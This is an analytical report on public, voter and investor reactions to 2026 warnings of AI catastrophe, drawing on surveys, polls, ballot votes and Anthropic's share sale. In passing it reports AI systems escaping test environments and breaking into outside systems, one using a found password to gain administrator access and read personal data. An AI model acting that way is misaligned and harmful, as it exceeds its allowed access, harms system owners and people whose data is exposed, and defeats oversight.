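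People who had heard a little about the argument before raised their estimates the most, by 12 points on average, while those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3. The ten self-described experts lowered theirs by an average of 4 points, but only two of them changed their answer.

The event is weak evidence about the wider public. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and already put the risk at about even odds, while the median estimate among AI researchers in a 2023 survey was 5%. The study had no control group, and Soares, who co-wrote it, also gave the talk. Kestin and Soares asked about previous knowledge only after the event, so people impressed by the talk may have underestimated how much they had known before.

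Still, other evidence suggests that knowledgeable people are harder to persuade. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), researchers gave AI experts short articles on AI safety, including an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The experts generally liked the articles, but the rise in their concern was small enough to be due to chance. If warnings mostly persuade people who are new to the argument, they should persuade fewer people as it becomes familiar. That may be one reason polls moved so little after the warnings of summer 2026.

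Researchers get much bigger numbers when they ask people whether a text changed their minds. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave 100 Americans one of four short texts about catastrophic risk. Of these readers, 79% said they were more concerned and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. But he didn't measure their views beforehand, and 20 of the 100 were his friends and family. The effects of the four texts did not differ significantly, although with 25 readers each, the study could have detected only a large difference.

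### Warnings that make people want to act

Warnings of extinction did badly in a survey that asked which messages would make people most likely to do something like sign a petition or contact their local representative. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Each person did this 15 times and saw every message about three times. This technique, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving every message a high mark, as they often do on ordinary rating scales.

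Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six. The result is more credible because the researchers had reason to hope for a different one. They want the public to press for rules against catastrophic risks, and they write that early warnings of mortal danger had moved them to act themselves.

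Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons. First, reminders of death make people anxious, and research on terror management suggests that they respond by avoiding the subject or holding more tightly to what they already believe. Second, people underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves ever faster seems unrealistic to them. Third, people engage most easily with things they can relate to their own lives, such as a child becoming too attached to a chatbot, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. The researchers acknowledge that they borrowed these explanations from work on other subjects and have not tested them for AI.

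Avoidance of death is the least convincing of the three explanations. If it were strong, Hoes and Gilardi's participants should have dismissed the extinction headlines, but their belief in the danger rose. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also involve death on a vast scale, and they outscored existential risk. A lack of personal connection fits the results better. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that people learn about Hiroshima at school, and that many who campaigned against nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s remembered the Second World War. The ranking doesn't count against every catastrophe warning, since a warning about an engineered plague would belong under weapons of mass destruction, which scored better.

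The ranking compares warnings only with one another, not with hearing no warning, so a message about extinction could come last and still make people slightly more likely to act. It is also based on respondents' predictions of their own behaviour, not on counts of signatures or phone calls. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Even the top-ranked theme might therefore produce less action than its score implies.

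These results are consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's. Their participants already worried more about immediate harms than about extinction, which left more room for extinction headlines to change their beliefs. When messages compete, the results mostly reflect the worries people already have, and far more people have worried about a job or a child than about superintelligence. A warning can therefore persuade people fairly well but do little to mobilise them.

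In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Toscano and Stone asked almost 6,200 Americans whether a candidate's position on AI made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Each respondent considered a Democratic or Republican candidate with one randomly chosen position. The survey was for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal attempts to block state AI laws. Wanting AI companies to be liable for harm to children helped candidates among both Trump and Harris voters. Supporting a federal block on state AI laws hurt Republican candidates in the states that Trump had won most heavily.

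Toscano and Stone caution that people don't reliably predict how they will vote, but the random assignment still makes it reasonable to compare positions. Their result supports the high ranking for children. They didn't test a candidate who warned of extinction, so it is unclear whether that warning would gain or lose votes.

### Company chiefs and a real incident

A warning's effect also depends on who gives it and whether anything similar has happened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script gave warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run the companies building AI, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

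In the second round, on 13 and 20 August, the researchers dropped the three executives and described how an OpenAI system had escaped its test environment in July and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. This worked with men and women of both ideologies. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They had previously dismissed future dangers as conjecture, but some now compared the incident to films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*.

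The incident was probably not the only cause of the change. The researchers also rewrote other parts of the script between rounds, acknowledging that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had drawn a weak response, with the claim that it is dehumanising. They never tested the executives against the incident in otherwise identical scripts. Engagious gives no participant numbers or dial scores, and focus groups are usually too small to represent a population. The findings are more useful for deciding what a proper experiment should compare than for estimating how many people would change their minds.

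*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports another study suggesting that concrete stories work better. The most compelling story had an identifiable victim, someone harmed by an AI-designed nerve agent. It was also the only hypothetical story; the others came from news reports. So a warning may not need to describe a real event if listeners can picture a particular person being hurt.

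Engagious found that participants in the first round supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government tests of AI systems, a compulsory "kill switch" and tighter controls on exporting AI chips. If people support these measures anyway, persuading them that AI could end humanity may add few supporters. It might still make supporters care more, but Engagious reports no measure of that. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation", while some liberals doubted that the government could enforce the rules.

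Reassurance about AI did no better than the executives' warnings. Engagious also tested a "techno-optimistic" script, and participants did not believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy. Toscano and Stone showed voters five public statements about AI without the speakers' names. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV's call for AI builders to cultivate moral discernment, 44% with Senator Josh Hawley's charge that AI works against "the working man", and 38% with Altman's hopes for faster scientific progress. The investor Marc Andreessen's statement that developing AI is a moral obligation, "far from a risk that we should fear", drew 32% agreement and 31% disagreement.

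### Does a warning make people want to race?

If the public hears a catastrophe warning as a message about rivalry, the warning should increase support for building powerful AI before China does. A 2019 report on American attitudes includes the closest thing to a test. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the experiment, in which all participants read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the US and China. Some then read a short article arguing that America should invest heavily to stay ahead. Others read that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from either Musk or the physicist Stephen Hawking. Everyone then judged two statements, one supporting more investment in military AI and the other supporting cooperation with China. Each statement mentioned a drawback of what it proposed.

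The article quoting Musk reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%. Hawking's article and the one in favour of competition had little effect. The Musk result is evidence against the idea that a warning makes people want to race, but Hawking's article gave the same warning, so the difference may be due to the speaker, the wording or chance. The article in favour of competition may have failed because even the control group had just read about an arms race. The experiment concerned war between states using AI, not AI that escapes human control.

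Many participants didn't see competition and cooperation as alternatives. Of those who supported cooperation with China, 29% also supported more military investment, and answers to the two statements were almost uncorrelated. Evidence that a warning raised support for restraint would therefore not show that it lowered support for racing. An experimenter would have to ask about both.

In the Existential Risk Observatory's early study, support for military involvement in AI development did not rise after participants saw warnings about extinction, which is also some evidence against the idea.

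Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) report in *Beyond Killer Robots* that people who see more risk in AI are also more likely to support its military use. They had expected the opposite. In January 2026 they surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the US, China and Germany, about six military uses of AI. They suggest that some people treat military AI as a strategic necessity, which would mean those people see AI's dangers as a reason to compete with rival countries. However, the survey did not give anyone a warning, so something else might make the same people both more aware of the risks and more willing to use the technology. Belief in AI's benefits was the strongest predictor of support. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in all nine countries.

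Telling people that China could lead in AI reduces their support for limiting AI development. In an undated advocacy poll by America's New Majority Project, 66% of Americans initially preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19% preferred policies that allow it. After respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 50% preferred limits and 33% preferred rapid development. The poll had no control group, and respondents could easily guess the question's purpose. The remaining support for limits is consistent with the April survey that Swartz described, in which most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

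Concern about China can also lead people to support an international agreement. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that if the US regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of them supported a binding international agreement. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, including the US and China. People chose between policy packages whose features varied at random, which shows how much each feature mattered to them. On average, they preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. However, people may doubt that China would keep an agreement, as 74% did in the poll by America's New Majority Project.

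### The experiment nobody has run

No one appears to have given people a warning about AGI and then measured whether they became more eager to race to build it or to invest in AI companies, or tested whether an argument about China cancels the warning's effect. The claim that the public hears danger in catastrophe warnings while elites hear opportunity and rivalry has therefore not been tested directly, even for the public.

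A suitable experiment would need four randomly assigned groups: one that reads a catastrophe warning, one that reads about China's progress in AI, one that reads both and one that reads neither. The China message would cancel the warning if the warning increased support for restraint on its own but made no difference to people who had also read about China:

effect of the warning alone = (warning only) − (neither)

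effect of the warning when China is mentioned = (both) − (China only)

Measuring the difference between these two effects takes about four times as many participants as measuring one of them with the same precision. Hoes and Gilardi's June 2024 experiment had 4,800 participants in four groups, probably enough to detect the complete cancellation of an effect as large as the one they found on the five-point scale. The researchers would also need to ask about restraint and racing separately.

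To test the effect on investment, researchers could give each participant a small sum of money and let them keep it or put some of it into a fund of AI shares. The choices would show whether a warning leads ordinary people to invest in AI as well as worry about it.

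## When public worry turns into political pressure

A warning can change what people believe about AI without changing how they vote, because most voters decide on a handful of issues and AI is rarely one of them. Jain reported for the online magazine The Argument on a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In that poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all those polled thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two.

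That leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly 7% of people who expected extinction ranked AI highly, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Rounding in the published figures could erase that gap or double it, but either way, people who expected extinction were hardly more likely to treat AI as a priority. Most voters who ranked AI highly didn't think extinction likely, so they presumably had something else in mind, such as jobs.

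The 27% measures agreement, and the 6% measures priority. A voter who expects extinction but picks grocery prices and health care as top issues probably won't base their vote on that expectation. The Argument's headline that these voters "don't care" goes too far, because each person could pick only two issues.

Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI's effects in their own lives. Voters in the same poll opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. He compares this with the Supreme Court's 2022 decision to overturn Roe v. Wade, which had protected abortion rights in the US. Polls had shown that ending Roe was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. If AI is similar, the 6% could rise very quickly after a crisis.

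The comparison with abortion has limits. Abortion already divided the two parties, so angry voters knew which one to punish. On AI, Labow reports that 23% of adults trust the Democrats more, 21% trust the Republicans more and 39% trust neither. A backlash also couldn't follow extinction itself, so it would have to follow a smaller crisis that people took as a sign of worse to come.

### The reach of Coxon's post

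Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 reached a far larger audience than earlier warnings from inside the industry. His post had over 115 million views the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and over 150 million the day after, according to Forlini (2026). Leike's similar post in May 2024 drew 6.1 million. Sharma's resignation in February 2026 drew roughly 1 million views in its first 48 hours, according to Lichtenberg, but his letter drew more than 7 million, according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*. Coxon therefore had roughly 20 to 150 times as many views as Sharma, depending on which count is right.

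Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the posts' overnight reach at more than 100 million people. But the number of views isn't the number of people reached, because one person can account for several views, and some views come from people scrolling past.

Coxon was also easier to believe than a chief executive. He told Axios that he had left two months before his equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Hubinger and two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, publicly supported his account, and Benton called it "broadly accurate". OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that summer that their models had broken out of test environments. Hinton and Leike had no such incidents to point to, so Coxon's warning may have reached further partly because he had better evidence.

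### Existing anger or a cascade

Lichtenberg offers two other explanations, neither of which depends on Coxon's warning being better than the earlier ones. One is that the public was already angry about data centres. There was no such backlash when Hinton left Google and gave his warning in May 2023. Even in September 2025, a Heatmap poll found the public evenly split on data centres, with 44% in support, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Three polling organisations found opinion turning against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey did not think it was good to build them rapidly, and 77% worried about electricity rates. Platformer describes the early wonder at chatbots turning into anger and organised opposition. People who already resented AI companies would have been ready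 to share an insider's charge that the companies were gambling with people's lives.

On this account, any credible warning after about March should have spread widely. The employees' letter of July 2026 doesn't fit that well. The signers published it a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped, yet Lichtenberg judges that politicians responded to Coxon faster, and with more agreement between the parties, than to any earlier episode. The letter doesn't refute the account, because a cautious request for government tools is less exciting to share than a resignation, but it does suggest that anger wasn't enough on its own.

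The other explanation is an availability cascade, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Someone expresses a belief, others repeat it, and the repetition makes it seem more plausible, whatever the evidence. The information cascade, a simpler related idea, shows how this can happen even among sensible people.

Suppose people take turns announcing whether a technology is dangerous. Each has heard the earlier announcements and has a private hunch that is right two times out of three. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they follow their own hunch. The first two people both announce "dangerous". The third person's hunch is "safe", but two hunches outweigh one, so they announce "dangerous" too. Everyone after them does the same for the same reason, whatever their own hunch. A thousand announcements contain no more information than the first two, and if danger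 and safety were equally likely at the start, there is a one in five chance that the whole crowd is wrong.

Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore not evidence of whether AI will kill people.

The two explanations predict different things. If the warning spread because people were already angry, those who shared it should mostly have disliked AI beforehand, their beliefs should have changed little, and interest should last as long as the grievances do. If it spread through a cascade, near-identical warnings should reach very different audiences for accidental reasons, such as which accounts shared them first. Belief in the danger should also spread to people with no earlier grievance, then weaken when others stop repeating the warning.

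Beliefs about AI's pace barely moved. Pollsters asked nearly the same question in February and in late September, two weeks after Coxon's post, and both times just under two-thirds of adults said AI was advancing too fast. This fits the anger explanation better and suggests that people passed on the warning without many of them changing their minds. The evidence on beliefs about extinction is thinner, because no pollster seems to have asked the same extinction question before and after the post. Both explanations could be partly right, since an angry audience makes a cascade easier to start.

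### The votes against data centres

On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centres, which AI depends on, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and 77% of voters rejected data centre development, according to Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Citizens, not elected officials, started more than half of the measures. Mahoney writes that voters everywhere else banned data centres or halted all planned ones. This is probably too strong, because Redbud Consulting's tracker of these votes, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), also includes size caps, zoning decisions and advisory questions.

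Voters and campaigners mostly talked about bills, water and land. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists their concerns as energy bills, land use, local control and the economic impact of AI. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time.

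Earlier votes in 2026 followed the same pattern. In June, 86% of voters in Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, backed a permanent ban on data centres. Its stated aims were to protect air, drinking water and public health and to prevent higher utility rates, according to E&E News' *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*. Daily Caller News Foundation (2026) reports that the proposed project would have used three times as much electricity as the rest of the city and stood less than 500 feet from the nearest home. In Michigan's August primaries, at least 14 candidates who opposed data centres beat rivals who supported them. Many of the winners wanted a moratorium, limits on water use and a rule making technology companies pay for sharply rising electricity costs, according to Inside Climate News' *Michigan Voters Just Sent a Resounding Message About Data Centers*.

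Better terms can also win people over. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* reports that, in a May 2026 test, a message in favour of building data centres while protecting consumers and the environment had a net score of +44, compared with +4 for a message in favour of slowing or stopping construction. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, support for a local ban fell by 19 points when the data centre came with safeguards. Cheaper electricity, though, would not reassure someone who opposed a data centre because AI might kill everyone.

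Opposition to data centres also predates the summer's warnings and did not visibly grow after them. Gallup found in March, before OpenAI's agents escaped, that about seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre near them. Quinnipiac found 72% opposed in late September, after Coxon's post, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

Some voters probably did have AI itself in mind. A few of Gallup's respondents gave a general dislike of AI as their reason, and Lichtenberg notes that Americans now oppose local data centres more than nuclear plants, which is hard to explain by water and noise alone. Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 Americans in November 2025, before opinion turned. People who expected a data centre to lower electricity prices were 36 points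 more likely to support one than people who expected higher prices. But accounting for pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life cut that gap by about half. Expected quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor.

"Quality of life" could include unease about AI, and the survey didn't ask about catastrophe. But data centres scored 0.51 on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), between petrochemical plants at 0.37 and car factories at 0.57, and people seemed to be judging them like any other large industrial project. Nearly two-thirds also expected a data centre to create long-term jobs, which gave even people worried about losing work to AI a reason to want one nearby.

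Objections to data centres also extend beyond the communities near them. In the *National Pre-election Study* (2026), which covered 3,915 likely voters in the last week of October, 52% thought new data centres were bad for the country and 26% thought they were good. The question described them as buildings that house computer servers and did not mention AI.

The votes show that Americans will restrain AI companies when a project affects them, but they are weak evidence that voters have heard and accepted a warning of catastrophe. Opposition can affect the companies in the same way whatever its motive. Lichtenberg cites a count of at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved over the summer to pause or restrict data centres. But a developer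 who loses in one town can often build in another, and a local ban doesn't change how a company tests or controls its models.

A data centre also gives people something to vote on. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, told EconoTimes that "AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address." Forlini complained that Coxon's post left readers anxious without telling them what to do. Nobody could vote on superintelligence in November, and an alarmed reader could do little more than sign a petition or write to a senator.

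### Where AI ranked in the midterms

AI was a secondary issue in the 2026 congressional elections. About four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), leaving about three in ten for all other issues combined. When exit polls asked about data centres by name, over half of voters called them a major factor, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But when Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters in July which one issue they most wanted local candidates to discuss, too few mentioned AI for it to make the published list.

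| Who reported it, and when people answered | What people could choose | AI or data centres | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain, May–June | Two top issues | AI: 6% | – |
| Pew Research Center, July | One issue, in their own words | AI: under 4% | Economic issues: 29% |
| EconoTimes, from an AP-NORC poll, 8–12 October | Several important issues | AI: 35% | Economy: 85%; Iran war: 64% |
| EconoTimes, from a Gallup poll, 1–19 October | "Extremely important" or a lower rating | Data-centre construction: 30% | Iran: 47% |
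| CBS News, November exit polls | Major factor or not | Data centres: over half | – |

*All dates are in 2026.*

Much of the difference between poll results comes from how many issues people are allowed to name. People who can name only one or two rarely choose AI, but many will add it to a longer list. Even this lower-priority concern matters to a candidate in a close race, though mainly as a reason to avoid the unpopular side. In the exit polls, most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, but many would have done so anyway, and most Republicans also opposed a local data centre.

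In a spring survey of senior congressional staff, only 6% expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues (Punchbowl News, *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026). By late August, local opposition to data centres had changed the midterm campaign and led President Trump to defend the industry, according to *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* (Levy, 2026).

It is harder to tell whether September's attention lasted. The best sign that it did is Navigator's polling, in which the share choosing AI as a priority was still rising in October. If Coxon's post had caused only a brief burst of interest, that share should have started to fall, though arguments over data centres during the campaign may have kept it up. Concern about AI's environmental impact had also been growing for a year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified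 before the midterms* (2026). Polls taken in early 2027, with no campaign under way, would be a better test, especially if they ask people who choose AI which of its effects they have in mind.

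## How investors respond to warnings

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 is the closest thing to a direct test of how investors treat a catastrophe warning, because every buyer could read one in the company's own prospectus. Investors bought more shares than Anthropic first offered, at a higher price than it first asked, so the warning did not deter enough of them to harm the sale. It is much harder to tell whether the buyers believed the warning, because a share price barely reflects a danger that would destroy every other investment as well. Investors do react to some warnings about AI. In February 2026, software companies' shares fell sharply just after a widely read essay described a scenario in which AI ruined established businesses.

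### What the prospectus warned of

The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reported the warning on 29 September, seven weeks before the sale. Anthropic made the prospectus public on 26 October. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) prints the prospectus's key sentence in full. In that sentence, Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI could pose existential risks to humanity without "appropriate safeguards, oversight, and security measures".

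The sentence attributes the concern to other people, makes the danger depend on poor safeguards and gives no probability. Amodei has been blunter elsewhere, putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, as Nolan notes. An investor who read only that sentence would have learned that some people were worried, but not how worried the chief executive was.

The risk section was unusually long. ABC News puts it at about 90 of roughly 300 pages, and Nolan counts 94. Mills (2026) writes in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that no other company in modern history has gone to such extremes in describing threats to humanity when selling shares. Much of the section was more concrete than the sentence about extinction. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator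 access, then collected more credentials and read someone's personal information. The company also wrote that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures.

Other risks were financial. Anthropic had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, but its customers could cut their spending fairly quickly. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

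### The sale and the first weeks of trading

According to Krudy's *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (2026), Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised at most $64 billion. On 18 November it settled on 980 million shares at $83, raising about a quarter more than that maximum. Trading began around midday on 19 November at $111.50, and the price reached $114.99 before falling back, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

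| Time | Price | Compared with the $83 offer price | Compared with the $111.50 opening trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November, opening trade | $111.50 | +34.3% | – |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17.1% | −12.9% |
| 20 November, close | about $88.90 | +7.1% | −20.3% |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | −1.3% | −26.5% |
| 4 December, close | $91.88 | +10.7% | −17.6% |

*The 20 November price follows from the 8.5% fall that day.*

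The first-day prices come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026), and the next day's fall from Almazora's *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (2026). The 24 November price comes from Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026), and the latest price from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026).

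Some professional investors advised against buying, but for ordinary financial reasons. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that the valuation was too high given the uncertainty about the size of the market and how well Anthropic could fend off competitors. The billionaire investor Ken Fisher thought buyers often get a better price long after a company goes public.

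### Why the price does not measure the reaction

On 19 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index of companies listed on the same exchange, fell 2.3%, so an event study of the first day gives:

first-day gain = (97.17 − 83) ÷ 83 = 17.1%

gain after adjusting for the market = 17.1 − (−2.3) = 19.4 percentage points

Read naively, this means investors valued Anthropic far more highly after the warning than the offer price implied. But only buyers who received shares in the sale itself could get them for $83. Anyone who bought at the opening trade had lost 12.9% by the close:

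(97.17 − 111.50) ÷ 111.50 = −12.9%

The second figure is hard to adjust for the market because the Nasdaq's 2.3% fall covers the whole day, while Anthropic's shares traded for only part of it. The gap between the two groups persisted through Friday's close, when buyers at the offer price were up 7% and buyers at the opening trade were down a fifth (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic’s $83 IPO*).

Neither figure isolates the effect of the warning. An event study needs a price from just before the news, and Anthropic's shares had no public price when the warning came out. By 19 November the warning had been public for seven weeks and the full prospectus for more than three weeks, so investors had already taken the warning into account or decided to ignore it.

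A rise on the first day is also normal, because underwriters, the banks that manage a share sale, typically set the price below what they expect the shares to trade at, as Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) explains. Comparing Anthropic's rise with that of similar companies would help only a little in judging the warning's effect. If the warning made investors less willing to pay, the underwriters would probably have set a lower offer price, and the first-day rise could have been the same size.

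The warning also appeared in Anthropic's prospectus. *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (Direct Message News, 2026) explains that US securities law obliges a company to tell buyers what could go wrong. Shareholders who lose money may sue over a danger the company left out, so its lawyers have good reason to include remote ones. Experienced investors know this, and may take a risk section less seriously than a researcher's resignation.

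The same prospectus gave investors a strong reason to buy. Anthropic's revenue was $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, against $4.6 billion in all of 2025 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The company had also lost $104 billion in nine months, much of it from a one-off charge. The share price reflects investors' reactions to all of this.

Prices after the first day are no easier to interpret. On 20 November Anthropic fell 8.5%, less than the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, which each fell more than 13%, but it still did badly for the week. Almazora attributes the wider fall in AI shares to Jensen Huang's departure as chief executive of Nvidia, rising interest rates, doubts about the returns on AI spending and souring public opinion about data centres, but does not list extinction as a cause. The public's objections may therefore already be costing investors money,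 even if most of those objections concern bills and land.

On 24 November Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price, which BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) called a striking reversal. Inquisitr found no clear cause. At that day's low of $75.61, the shares were about a third below their peak, although the warning had not changed.

Coxon's resignation on 8 September would be a better subject for an event study because it was a surprise, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares. Researchers could instead look at listed companies that sell chips and computing power to both. Those companies' shares are a much less direct measure, because AI companies might respond to a warning by spending more on safety and still buy as many chips.

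### The members of the public who bought

The buyers included ordinary savers, for whom Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares, worth up to about $16 billion at the offer price (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Individual investors traded about $772 million of the shares on the first day, more than for any debut since Vanda Research began tracking such trades in 2012 (Almazora).

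Few members of the public bought Anthropic shares on the first day of trading. Among people who manage their own investments at Vanguard, a large US fund company, about 22 in 10,000 did. That was less than half the proportion who bought SpaceX on its first day in June, though Anthropic's first session was shorter. The median Anthropic buyer put in about $1,950, or 1.1% of their portfolio.

Most people who invest for themselves ignore most new shares, and some of Vanguard's customers may have thought the price too high, so the low figure isn't evidence that the warning put savers off. The other 99.8% didn't necessarily avoid the company either, since people can hold a share through a fund without choosing it.

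Men made up 71% of Vanguard's Anthropic buyers but 55% of its investors. Women were more worried about AI than men in every poll that reported results by sex, which could partly explain the imbalance. It could equally reflect a general tendency for men to buy more newly listed shares. Knowing the proportion of men among SpaceX buyers would help to separate these explanations, since SpaceX's staff did not issue the same kind of public warning.

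### What analysts said

In the week of Coxon's resignation, Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, answered "No" when asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse, according to Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*. He said that whether a company might end civilisation doesn't come up in his meetings. Mandeep Singh, who leads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, said the focus was on how much revenue these companies could earn, given how fast they had grown.

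Axios also gave a reason why a grave warning could be good for shareholders. If AI is powerful enough to threaten humanity, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves. This reasoning underlies the accusation by some of Anthropic's critics that the company uses its warnings to sell its products.

The argument works best for threats from people who misuse AI. A bank that fears AI-assisted hackers has good reason to pay for a model that finds its weaknesses first. The argument works much less well for threats from AI that escapes human control, because buying more of the same technology wouldn't protect the customer and might add to the danger. A government that took this threat seriously could also restrict the sale of powerful AI, which would reduce the companies' revenue.

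Other investors thought the warnings could cost them money. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Axios that opinions were "all over the map", and that some feared the talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in a company and dilute its shareholders. Anthropic's prospectus listed nationalisation among its political risks (Nolan). David Sacks, an investor close to President Trump, had already said the sale must be paused until someone investigated Coxon's claims.

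Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, worried far more about an operational or security failure with financial consequences than about the end of humanity. His example was CrowdStrike, a security company that lost much of its market value after releasing a faulty software update.

Two of the four people Axios quoted described a danger to the company or its shareholders, which complicates the claim that investors hear only opportunity. Malek's concern overlaps with the public's, because a model that breaks into other companies' systems could hurt its owner's share price and also be an early sign of the loss of control that Coxon feared.

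The interviews are weak evidence about investors as a whole. Axios chose the interviewees, whose job is to assess companies, not risks to civilisation. A fund manager who thought extinction likely might also avoid saying so in front of clients. But Hobbs and Fisher did not mention extinction in Krudy's November interviews either, though they had good reason to list their objections to the sale.

Business journalists joked about the subject. Two days after Coxon's post, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) listed mock risk factors, in which a company told investors it could not guarantee that its products wouldn't cause civilisation to collapse. The real prospectus, published less than seven weeks later, contained the same warning in serious language.

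### Why a rational investor may ignore extinction

An investor who believes the warning still has little reason to sell AI shares in particular, because the chance of extinction cancels out of a comparison between a share and a bond that pay out at the same time. It matters slightly more when investments pay out at different times. If *h* is the chance of extinction in any one year and *r* is the interest rate, then:

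value today of a payment due in *t* years = payment × (1 − *h*)^*t* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

Hubinger estimates at least a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. If the chance is 10%, spread evenly over the decade, and the danger continues at the same rate afterwards, the yearly chance is about 1%. A payment due next year then loses about 1% of its value, one due in ten years loses 10%, and one due in thirty years loses 27%.

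Hubinger's 27% estimate applies equally to the profits of an AI company, the profits of a supermarket and the repayment of a thirty-year government bond. An investor who accepts it would sensibly favour investments that pay out soon, or spend the money.

The prospect of a shorter future puts AI shares at a small disadvantage. Before the fall on 20 November, Anthropic's price was about 40 times its sales over the previous year, according to a Reuters calculation that Almazora reports. Buyers at that price are paying for profits many years away, so they lose more from a shorter future than the owners of a company that earns most of its money now. But the same applies to any fast-growing company, whether or not it works on AI.

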